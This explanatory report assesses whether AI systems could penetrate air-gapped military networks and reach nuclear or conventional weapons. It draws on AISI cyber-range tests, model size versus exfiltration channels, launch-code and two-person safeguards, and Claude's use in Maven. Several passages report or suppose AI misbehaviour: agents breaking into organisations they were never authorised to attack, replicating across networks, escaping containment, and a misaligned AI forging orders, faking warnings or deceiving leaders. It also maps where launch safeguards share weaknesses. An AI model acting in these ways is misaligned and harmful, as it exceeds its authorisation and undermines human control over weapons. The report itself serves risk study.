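Once code has crossed the gap, it can't do much without a flaw, a stolen password or a badly configured machine. AI has improved greatly at finding these. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results of FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63 percent of the time on the easy challenges, 30 percent on the medium ones and 39 percent on the hard ones. The rates for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither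 model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are evidently rough. Still, an encryptor or a guard on a classified network should be about as hard to defeat as anything in the Elite category, and no published test of a model seems to have included either. The computers behind the guard are easier to attack, because many run ordinary commercial software and a USB drive bypasses the guard.

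AI agents have also broken into live systems that nobody had told them to attack. The trade news site Help Net Security mentions two cases in which agents got in without permission. They entered the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, and government computers in the Australian Medicare case. *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models hacked outside organisations during security tests after the testers inadvertently gave them internet access.

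All of these agents and their victims were on connected systems, so no agent crossed an air gap. The incidents are evidence of weak containment. They also show that an AI can attack real organisations without anyone ordering it to, which makes that part of the worry more concrete.

### Working unaided inside

The best public evidence on what a model can do inside a network comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections for a test called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

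AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3. Ten attempts are too few to say precisely how much better the newer version of Mythos Preview was, since a difference of three could easily be luck. It is more certain that models from both companies could finish the attack.

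The simulation was easier to attack than a real network. The model began with access to the network, and the designers had put vulnerabilities there for it to find. It faced no defenders and little or no defensive software, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

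AISI then built a harder test, which models had also solved by the end of the year. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* stresses that nobody deliberately left a route through Zero Energy, which is the main difference from The Last Ones. The testers gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research network.

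GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cybersecurity test in all 12 runs, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut one other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had spent five months on the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

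The models' methods are more relevant to isolated networks than their score is. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. An intruder who knew little about a secret network in advance would have to work in much the same way. Once inside, the intruder could in principle gather some of the target knowledge that Stuxnet's makers gathered beforehand, at least for the parts of the network that run commercial software.

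There are many reservations, most of them made by AISI itself. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and some of Windows' protections. The network had automated security software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than it had intended, though they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to correct this and to test the models from starting points both inside and outside the network.

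Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. The second point matters for military networks because fifteen hours of experiments leave traces, and a failed experiment may leave more than a successful one. Yet AISI thinks it underestimated the models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

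One limitation AISI listed is that Zero Energy runs entirely on the company's own premises, without the cloud services most firms now depend on. That makes it a poor model of an ordinary business but probably a better one of a traditional isolated network. It also lacks real users and old equipment. SIPRNet has plenty of both, and either might help an intruder.

Models are improving too quickly for old results to be very reassuring. AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and the two models it reported on that spring exceeded even that trend. Those models completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them properly.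 The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

In all these tests, the model was in constant contact with the network it attacked, which matters little when the target is a company but a great deal when it is air-gapped. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off, but presumably only the simulated network was cut off, while the model ran on separate servers and sent its commands in. An AI outside a real air gap could not send commands this way. If a USB drive passed between the two sides once a week, and each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones needed only one exchange, the attack would take more than seven months. In a real attack, some steps would need many exchanges. The model would have to run inside the air-gapped network to work at anything like the speed in the tests.

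### Whether the model itself could cross

A frontier model is a very large file. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. If the only route across the gap carried 1,000 bits a second, about the speed of the radio leaks from memory chips that Guri's group demonstrated, the transfer would take about 266 years. A 500-kilobyte program would cross in about 67 minutes.

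Software written by an AI can therefore get into networks that the AI itself cannot. A 500-kilobyte program is large enough to do harm. Dubber and Lazar point out that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, each a few hundred kilobytes long and unable to adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. Both worms spread through connected networks, so they are evidence of what small programs can do, but not of how such programs would get into SIPRNet.

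The 266-year figure applies only to a very slow channel. A two-terabyte portable drive could hold all of Mistral Large 4, and a fast one could copy it in under an hour. One way to carry the model in would be on an approved drive, like those that apparently carried the malware at Creech. Someone checking the drive is more likely to notice a terabyte of unexplained data than a small program, but the model's size alone would not stop a person from bringing it in.

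It would then need somewhere to run. To work at a useful speed, a model has to be held in the memory of specialised processors. A common AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Mistral Large 4 would need at least 14 of them, plus some room for its working data. Office computers on a Secret network don't have such processors. Installing the model may be easier than finding suitable machines. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* mentions Anthropic experiments in which agents got models running on different hardware and replicated across a network. A military that installs these processors for its own AI would also create places where an intruding model could run.

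Dubber and Lazar consider a similar objection, that a model is so large that someone would notice it copying itself. They answer that several well-known thefts moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time. They add that an agent could install full copies only where it found idle processors and leave small loading programs elsewhere, or divide one model among many machines. This answer is reasonable for the internet, with its billions of devices, but much weaker for an isolated network, where a loading program has nowhere to fetch the model from and there may be no idle processors. Dubber and Lazar also concede that delays and limited bandwidth would slow a model spread across distant machines.

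Size is much less of a barrier for smaller models. A model with eight billion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, takes up four gigabytes. It would fit on a cheap USB stick and run on many ordinary laptops, though slowly. Even the channel of 1,000 bits a second would carry it across in about a year. Whether it could do what the attackers did then depends on how capable a model of that size can be.

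There is some evidence about the abilities of models that an attacker could copy, but less about small models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which did not finish. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

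These leading open models are probably still far too large for an office computer, and AISI compared models by release date, not size. But developers have repeatedly matched a large model's abilities with a smaller one a year or two later. If that continues, size will become less of a barrier, first on networks with a few powerful machines and later on ordinary ones. Nobody has shown publicly that a model small enough for a laptop can attack a hardened network by itself.

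### An effect without a return path

The closest public test to Stuxnet's kind of damage is Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulations. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network was small and undefended, and the model again began with access. It could presumably also see the result of each command before choosing the next.

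An AI outside the air gap could write a self-contained program like Stuxnet, and nothing in the tests suggests that writing the code would be the hard part. The program would still need an accurate description of its target. An AI inside the gap would need less advance knowledge because it could adjust to what it found, but its size and hardware requirements would be obstacles.

The US Army wants something closer to the second kind. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes a project codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, based on documents obtained by The Intercept. Army Cyber Command is running the project with a defence non-profit in Georgia, mainly for offensive missions. On its project page, the non-profit says the agents should be lightweight and stealthy, should work in air-gapped as well as cloud environments, and "must operate with minimal human oversight". According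 to Help Net Security, the Army wants the agents to find and disable targets and to report back as little as possible. Army Cyber Command says a person checks the work of the agents it uses on its own networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*.

ECHOTRIBBLE is not known to have produced a working tool. Tom's Hardware describes the project as at an early stage of prototyping and assessment. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, a short French news report, says five companies presented proposals in early October 2026 and the Army picked one for a future contract. A list of requirements shows what a customer wants, and armies often ask for things that suppliers cannot deliver.

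The phrase "air-gapped environments" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent must cross an air gap, or only that it must keep working on a network with no outside connection. A scenario the Army showed suppliers fits the second reading better. It begins after someone has loaded the agent onto a laptop, so even in the Army's own plan, a person seems to have carried the agent across the gap. The agent then finds other devices on the same network and makes copies suited to each.

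ECHOTRIBBLE does support one of Dubber and Lazar's predictions. They expected rivalry to push states towards autonomous cyber agents before anyone had fully tested them, partly because an agent that could retaliate after its government had been cut off would be a cheap deterrent. A state building an agent for isolated networks could also supply what a misaligned AI could not easily obtain alone, including the intelligence, the test equipment and the person with the laptop. If such an agent then pursued the wrong target, it would already be past the barrier. William Marcellino, a RAND scientist who studies military AI, told The Intercept that current public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a young soldier recognise when an order or a situation calls for holding back.

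Dubber and Lazar's technical argument has held up only partly. They called the last stage of the kill chain the weakest link, and thought an attack would need several specialised AI tools with another AI directing them. They saw joining these parts together as the main remaining task, but in AISI's tests single general-purpose models planned and finished whole attacks, so this was easier than they expected, at least in simulations without defenders. Their scenario of an agent that survives by spreading copies around the world depends on the internet, so little of it applies to a network with a few controlled connections.

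Dubber and Lazar also reply to the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to work unsupervised. They argue that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, because traffic follows published rules and each packet carries labels. That is true of the commercial routers and Windows machines that make up much of SIPRNet, but less likely to be true of the equipment that controls a weapon, where the formats may be secret and a wrong guess may do nothing. Dubber and Lazar worry more about power and water supplies than about strategic weapons, where they think physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm.

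## What stands between access to a network and control of a weapon

An intruder who controlled every computer on SIPRNet probably still could not launch an American nuclear missile. A launch requires a decision by the president, a coded order, and several people in separate places who must each act on it. Conventional weapons have fewer safeguards of this kind. With either kind of weapon, an intruder might do serious harm without firing anything, by misleading the people who can fire or cutting off their communications.

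### From warning to launch in the United States

Public timelines usually describe the most hurried case, in which the president orders a launch before incoming missiles land. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, the president deliberates from about the 10th minute to the 17th. The order goes out by the 20th minute, and crews have checked it by the 22nd. A president who struck first or chose to wait out an attack could take far longer.

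The sequence begins with warning, which depends heavily on computer networks. Cortino and Murphy explain that satellites detect missiles within minutes of launch and ground radars then track them. Computers combine the readings and predict where the missiles will land. People still decide whether to believe the result. Early-warning teams confirm that an attack is under way, and the president then joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders.

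The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Officers can advise, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. A military aide carries a case known as the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose a plan without a computer. But almost everything the president knows about an incoming attack will have arrived over a network, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts expect the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb it.

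Next, the president has to prove their identity. A duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters, and the president answers from a laminated card called the "biscuit". If the codes match, the centre takes this as proof that the order comes from the president or a surviving successor, according to the defence magazine War on the Rocks. An intruder cannot hack a laminated card, but the Pentagon must also keep a record of the right answers somewhere. The check establishes only identity, so a president deceived by a false warning would still pass it.

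The order then goes out over networks, which are essential to this step. The command centre has been listening to the conference and can start preparing the order before the president finishes. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says that the centre needs a couple of minutes to send a message shorter than a tweet, over several channels at once, directly to the submarine, bomber and missile crews. The message gives the war plan, launch time, unlock codes and authentication codes. In Global Zero's timeline, it also reaches the whole nuclear chain of command.

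The crews check the message against codes they already hold. For land-based missiles, they then enable the missile with a code, a step that a code controller quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* compares to cocking a gun. To fire, both members of a crew must turn a key and a set of switches together. This sends one "launch vote" to the missile, which needs votes from two separate crews. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes an older trainer in which the two keys are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both.

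A message cannot turn a launch key, but the keys only produce electrical signals, which an intruder on the missile field's cables might try to imitate. Encryption supplied by the National Security Agency defends against this. The base calls the encryption "virtually uncrackable", which is weak evidence because the base is praising its own security, but nobody has publicly shown otherwise. Cortino and Murphy also mention equipment on Navy aircraft that can launch the missiles if the underground crews cannot, which gives defenders another route to guard.

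### Codes, locks and the two-person rule

Permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming without a code, matter less than their reputation suggests for the missiles that are most ready to fire. War on the Rocks reports that technicians unlock the links on silo-based and submarine-launched missiles before fitting the warheads.

Nuclear missile and bomber crews do not hold all the codes they need to use their weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, explains that a land-based missile crew needs a launch code from outside, a submarine crew needs an authorisation code, and a bomber crew needs a code for a circuit that must operate before its weapons can arm. These codes come with the president's order, so neither a crew that wanted to start a war by itself nor an AI that had taken over the crew's computers would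 have them.

Stolen launch codes also go out of date. Airmen change the codes for land-based missiles every year and must visit the launch sites in person to do it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*. One visit takes up to 20 hours.

The warhead has its own locks. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for a nuclear explosion. A switch called a stronglink lets energy through the barrier only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, and any other pattern makes it lock up. Modern warheads typically have two stronglinks with different patterns. One pattern represents human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon cannot store it. The other often comes from a sensor that detects the expected flight. A missile warhead, for example, will not arm until it has left the atmosphere and come back.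 Other components, called weaklinks, fail early in a fire or crash and leave the weapon unable to explode.

The Pentagon limits the chance of a premature nuclear explosion before a warhead receives its enabling and arming signals to one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. These figures are reassuring about lightning and plane crashes, which are very unlikely to produce the right signal pattern by chance, but they do not measure security against an intruder who has obtained the pattern.

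The two-person rule requires at least two vetted people who understand the task to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to recognise a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. Vetting includes a security investigation, a medical screening and an interview, and supervisors keep evaluating people afterwards.

Under a less familiar rule, the Department of Defense bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's controls. If an AI tried to recruit one insider, the people who know most about defeating those controls would not be the ones with physical access to the weapon.

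### A forged order

The worst possibility is that an AI sends the crews an order of its own. The order would need valid authentication and unlock codes as well as the right format, and the AI would have to get it onto the right channels. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, rates command posts as the hardest part of a nuclear system to attack through cyberspace. An attacker would need to tamper physically with fibre-optic cables on the defender's soil, or intercept encrypted signals from within line of sight of a satellite or radio link.

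If an order used genuine stolen codes, nothing in the message itself would show the crew that the president had not sent it. Their job is to check the message and act on it quickly. Having two people in each capsule and a second crew would help very little, since all of them would be checking the same message. The best remaining chance of stopping the launch might be that the order also reaches senior commanders, who would have a few minutes at most to ask the Pentagon why it had sent one.

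The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* says that proposals to reform American launch procedures aim to prevent an unwise first strike by a president, not an unauthorised launch. This suggests that specialists consider the codes fairly secure, but it does not test whether they are.

### A false warning

An intruder who could not forge an order might still provoke a real one with a false warning. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a computer in live use. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which reported no missiles, and judged the alarm false within minutes.

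In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin uses this alarm to argue against relying on AI to decide whether an attack is real. He thinks an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. A realistic exercise produces the same data as a real attack, so someone had to look beyond the data to see that the alarm was false.

That is true of an AI that receives only the corrupted computer's data. But the tape did not affect the satellites or radars, so an AI connected directly to them could in principle have noticed the same contradiction the officers did. The important safeguard in 1979 was a second source of information that the error had not affected. An AI could use such a source, or it could lead commanders who trust its summary to stop checking the source themselves.

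A deliberate deception would be harder to catch than a misplaced tape, because the deceiver would try to falsify the second source too. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes data manipulation as the most dangerous kind of cyberattack on nuclear forces. Interfering with one satellite or radar would achieve little, since computers compare many sensors and can discard readings that do not fit. The centres that combine the readings are more attractive targets, because there are few of them and their software is complicated enough that operators may not understand how it reached a result. If operators discovered even small alterations, they might stop trusting any of their information in the middle of a crisis.

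The article claims that such manipulation could make the chance of accidental nuclear use "extraordinarily high". It offers no case in which that happened, and in 1979 people did not believe a false warning that showed a complete, realistic attack. In the wider debate that CRS describes, some analysts note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and argue that an option to launch within minutes makes any such mistake potentially fatal. Others reply that a president today would probably not mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, and could always wait for more.

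Both sides have a point, but the second argument depends on the warning looking ambiguous. An intruder would try to make it look clear, and would probably choose a moment when an attack already seemed likely. Codes and keys don't protect against this, because if the president believes the warning and orders a launch, the order is genuine and every later safeguard is designed to let it through.

### Blocked communications

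On 23 October 2010, a launch control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for most of an hour with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force. Investigators traced the outage to an improperly installed circuit card and found no sign of an attack. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft.

Nothing came close to launching. A missile that receives no valid order stays where it is, so in that narrow sense a communications failure is safe. Cortino and Murphy describe the two demands on the American system as "always/never": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. Losing contact undermines the first demand. Strategic Command tries to measure how well the system meets it. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a 2020 instruction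 that defines reliability as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out.

The outage also affected the second demand. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, pointed out that during that hour the crews could not have seen whether someone else was trying to launch their missiles. When the system cannot authenticate a launch site electronically, older U.S. Air Force safety rules require guards to stay there continuously. A two-person team must investigate any unauthorised change in the site's security status and report back by voice in a way the crew can verify.

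One loose card cut off communication with 50 missiles, so a capable intruder inside the same equipment could presumably have done the same. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued that redundancy would make it much harder to cut off the entire force, but a misaligned AI might find even a partial failure useful. A government that suddenly lost contact with some of its weapons could mistake the failure for the start of an attack. It might then put its forces on higher alert or let more officers launch without asking permission, both of which would make accidents more likely, according to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*.

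The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 officials and specialists, where someone raised the idea that an AI agent could take over the system and prevent a nuclear launch. Blocking a launch might not always be harmful, but few governments would find the possibility reassuring. If enemies believed it, they might doubt that a country could retaliate.

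### Tampering before a weapon goes on duty

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines armed with Trident missiles, and officials have long answered questions about hacking by pointing out that a submarine on patrol is isolated. It stays hidden underwater, has no internet connection, and receives radio messages but seldom sends any. In June 2017 the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank that favours disarmament, disputed that this made the submarines safe. BASIC accepted that attacking a submerged submarine from a distance would be very difficult, but argued that somebody could plant malicious code while companies were building the vessel, refitting it in port or updating its software, and that the code could stay dormant until the submarine was at sea.

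The officials were right that isolation at sea keeps out an attacker who has to send commands in real time, but it does nothing about code already on board, as BASIC argued and as Stuxnet showed at Natanz. Neither position settles how likely such tampering is. BASIC showed that opportunities existed but not that anyone had used one, and outsiders cannot inspect the software or the shipyards' security.

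*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* gives a reason to expect supply-chain attacks on nuclear weapons to be rare. Infiltrating the supply chain for a weapon's parts, such as its computer chips, would take years of planning, and the article describes this as both the most dangerous and the most difficult type of attack. Its main concern is that an attacker could disable many weapons at once and then feel safe to strike first. Disabling a weapon is also much easier than making it explode, because a warhead needs several signals to arrive correctly before it detonates, and one bad component can stop it from working.

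British submarines are unusual in that their crews must be able to fire without a code from shore, because a commander may have to act on a letter of last resort after London has been destroyed. An American crew needs such a code, so the British system relies more on the people and physical controls on board.

Physical checks can catch some tampering. The Air Force's rules require a two-person team to put seals on sensitive equipment and to inspect every seal when one crew relieves another. A broken seal is a sign that someone may have opened a cabinet. But an intact seal doesn't rule out altered software that the supplier delivered before the team sealed the cabinet, and the approved drives that apparently carried malware into Creech would not have broken a seal either.

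### Conventional weapons

Most weapons have no comparable protections. Commanders at many levels can order an attack with artillery or anti-ship missiles without the president's authorisation or a code from Washington, and crews use the same controls in training as in war. This is reasonable, because a conventional force that needed presidential permission for every shot would lose. But an intruder who reaches the computer inside a conventional weapon may therefore have fewer separate barriers left to defeat.

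In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that military testers who attacked weapons under development between 2012 and 2017 had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all of them. In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some programmes had installed commercial software without changing its default password. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

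The testers mostly used simple tools, so an AI with the abilities that AISI has measured would probably have compromised these systems easily. Programme officials objected at the time that some of the tests were unrealistic. That may have been fair in some cases, since a tester can start with access that an enemy would first have to gain, but a password that someone could guess in nine seconds is a weakness even if the test was unrealistic.

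GAO reviewed the subject again in March 2021 and found partial improvement. The Pentagon was testing its weapons' security more often and had better access to specialists. But of the five weapons contracts GAO examined, three had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. If a contract doesn't require security, the company can reasonably leave it out or charge extra to add it later. Five contracts are a small sample, and the review is now old. Neither report shows how well a weapon in service in 2026 would resist an attack, but both make it unwise to assume that a weapon is secure because its designers thought about a human enemy.

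Conventional weapons have some protections that do not depend on software. Many need a crew to load, aim or launch them, and a ship's captain who sees a missile tube open without an order can try to intervene. The variety of weapons also helps, as the variety of equipment does in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But an intruder that could alter a target list could redirect an attack without controlling the weapon.

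Conventional and nuclear systems are less separate than the difference in their safeguards suggests. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes GAO's finding that most nuclear command systems also support conventional missions. An attack on an ordinary warning satellite or communications link could therefore look like an attack on nuclear forces. Lin describes a related case, in which a commander lets an AI launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming, even though the AI has no connection to any nuclear system.

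### Which barriers fail together

As with human guardians, several barriers protect much better if they fail for different reasons. If four barriers each stop 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in 10,000 gets through when they fail independently, but one in 10 gets through when they always fail together. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has published real ones.

Real barriers presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, but even a small shared weakness makes success much more likely. If one attempt in 100 exploits a flaw common to all four barriers, at least one in 100 will succeed, which is 100 times the rate for independent barriers. Removing the flaw would lower that rate, but adding a fifth barrier with the same flaw would not.

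Some barriers in the launch sequence look separate but depend on the same things. The four people in two capsules who must agree to fire all rely on the same message and set of codes. The president's advisers can disagree, but they have probably all seen the same warning data. Several communication channels carry an order written by one command centre. Weapons of the same type may share a chip, navigation system or piece of software, so a single flaw could affect all of them.

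Other barriers are much more independent. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, while radars track the missile itself, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not affect the other. The two stronglinks in a warhead need different patterns, one from a person and one usually from the weapon's flight. Code changes that require a visit to the silo do not depend on the network that an intruder might have entered. Under the Sigma 14 rule, different people hold two things that an attacker needs.

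Judged by the barriers an intruder would face, the United States is far better protected against a forged order than against a false warning. To forge an order, an intruder has to defeat several kinds of barriers, including secret codes, encryption and dedicated links. To succeed with a false warning, the intruder has to deceive people who rely on the same sources of information and have minutes to decide. The keys, codes and locks would not stop an order the president gave because of a false warning, since they exist to carry out the president's decision.

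Conventional weapons have the same weakness for a different reason. If the weapon's computer controls the aiming, the firing and the crew's display, an intruder who takes over that computer may defeat all three checks at once. A mechanical safety catch would add a real second barrier, which another password on the same machine might not do.

### Bad advice and a rogue launch

Lin says that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, and he calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature. He sees a large middle ground between that and harmless uses such as autocomplete, and lists six conditions that each make a use of AI less risky. The first three are that mistakes have small consequences, that the commercial world is doing something similar the military can learn from, and that people have time to review the output. The other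 three are that there is a clear way to tell whether the output was right, that the rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails, and that there is an independent way to limit the damage from the worst failure.

Predicting when a missile's parts will need replacing fits these conditions well because engineers can check the part, companies already make such predictions for aircraft, and a mistake usually does little harm. Recommending a response to an attack does badly, since there may be no time to review the recommendation and no right answer to compare it with. Lin advises that a use which meets more of the six conditions is more likely to make sense, but he does not combine them into a score because they measure different things.

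His conditions mostly concern honest mistakes, and a misaligned AI could meet several of them and still be dangerous. An AI that schedules maintenance might behave well for years and then recommend leaving a faulty part in place. Time for review helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. The conditions about separation and independent limits offer better protection because they do not depend on the AI's intentions.

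Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control in some places. It might help screen people who work with nuclear weapons by flagging new information for a person to examine. It might also recognise authorised staff by the way they walk. These uses are sensible as long as the AI is not the only check. If an AI alone decided who could enter, an intruder who corrupted it could let in the wrong person.

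The workshop at the Federation of American Scientists reached similar conclusions about maintenance and decision-making, but its participants also counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses. They meant the older, rule-based software that the United States already uses to merge data from several sources. Lin's example from 1979 shows why classing early warning as lower-stakes needs care. Software that merges data is low-risk only while people can still look at the separate readings. Once it interprets the readings for them, it is much closer to advising them about an attack.

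Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms-control official who works on global risk at the federation, thinks the real worry is bad automation and bad advice, not an AI that launches missiles by itself. The launch sequence supports his view, because an AI launching missiles itself would have to get around codes and keys, while one giving bad advice would act through the people entitled to use them. RAND also listed deceiving leaders among the ways an AI might bring about a launch.

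People also tend to believe machines, a tendency called automation bias. Participants at the federation's workshop noted that people sometimes follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. Lin imagines a system in which AI handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, which the national leader then approves. A human would be in the loop, as American policy requires, but would have only the information the AI supplied.

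Shanahan worries that leaders may not know when AI has influenced the assessments they receive. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal launch procedures. That fits the workshop's findings only if older, rule-based software is excluded. But he considered it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about an enemy's conventional forces, and a later assessment might draw on the summary without mentioning the model. When that assessment reached the president, it might be that nobody in the room knew AI had shaped it. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would at least prompt someone to ask for the original reports, much as the officers at NORAD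 did when they called the radar stations.

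## Frontier AI models installed on classified networks

Frontier models have run inside American classified networks since about late 2024. Most of the public evidence concerns one system, the Maven Smart System. Officials have announced much more than they have shown to be running.

### Claude's arrival and removal

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to operate in the Pentagon's classified environment. To run Claude there, Anthropic relied on a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which, according to Fortune (2026), operated the secure software and the cloud computers that hosted the model.

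Claude did much of its work inside Maven, Palantir's targeting software. Maven puts sensor and intelligence feeds on one screen, where users can identify targets, weigh responses and follow the results, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). People familiar with the system told the BBC that analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. MyJoyOnline carried the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

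One of the BBC's sources said officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. The source had seen a Palantir demonstration, which is weak evidence of how often officials did this. If the account is right, AI was already shaping what senior officers read about a conventional war, much as Shanahan feared it might shape nuclear assessments.

Claude's removal began with a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for dropping the company's products. He also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries.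 MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge sided with Anthropic in August over the broader federal restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September by two votes to one.

Accounts conflict on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude in Maven. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that "about 90%" had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But the BBC's sources, including former officials and contractors, said Claude was still in use the week before, within Maven and in operations against Iran.

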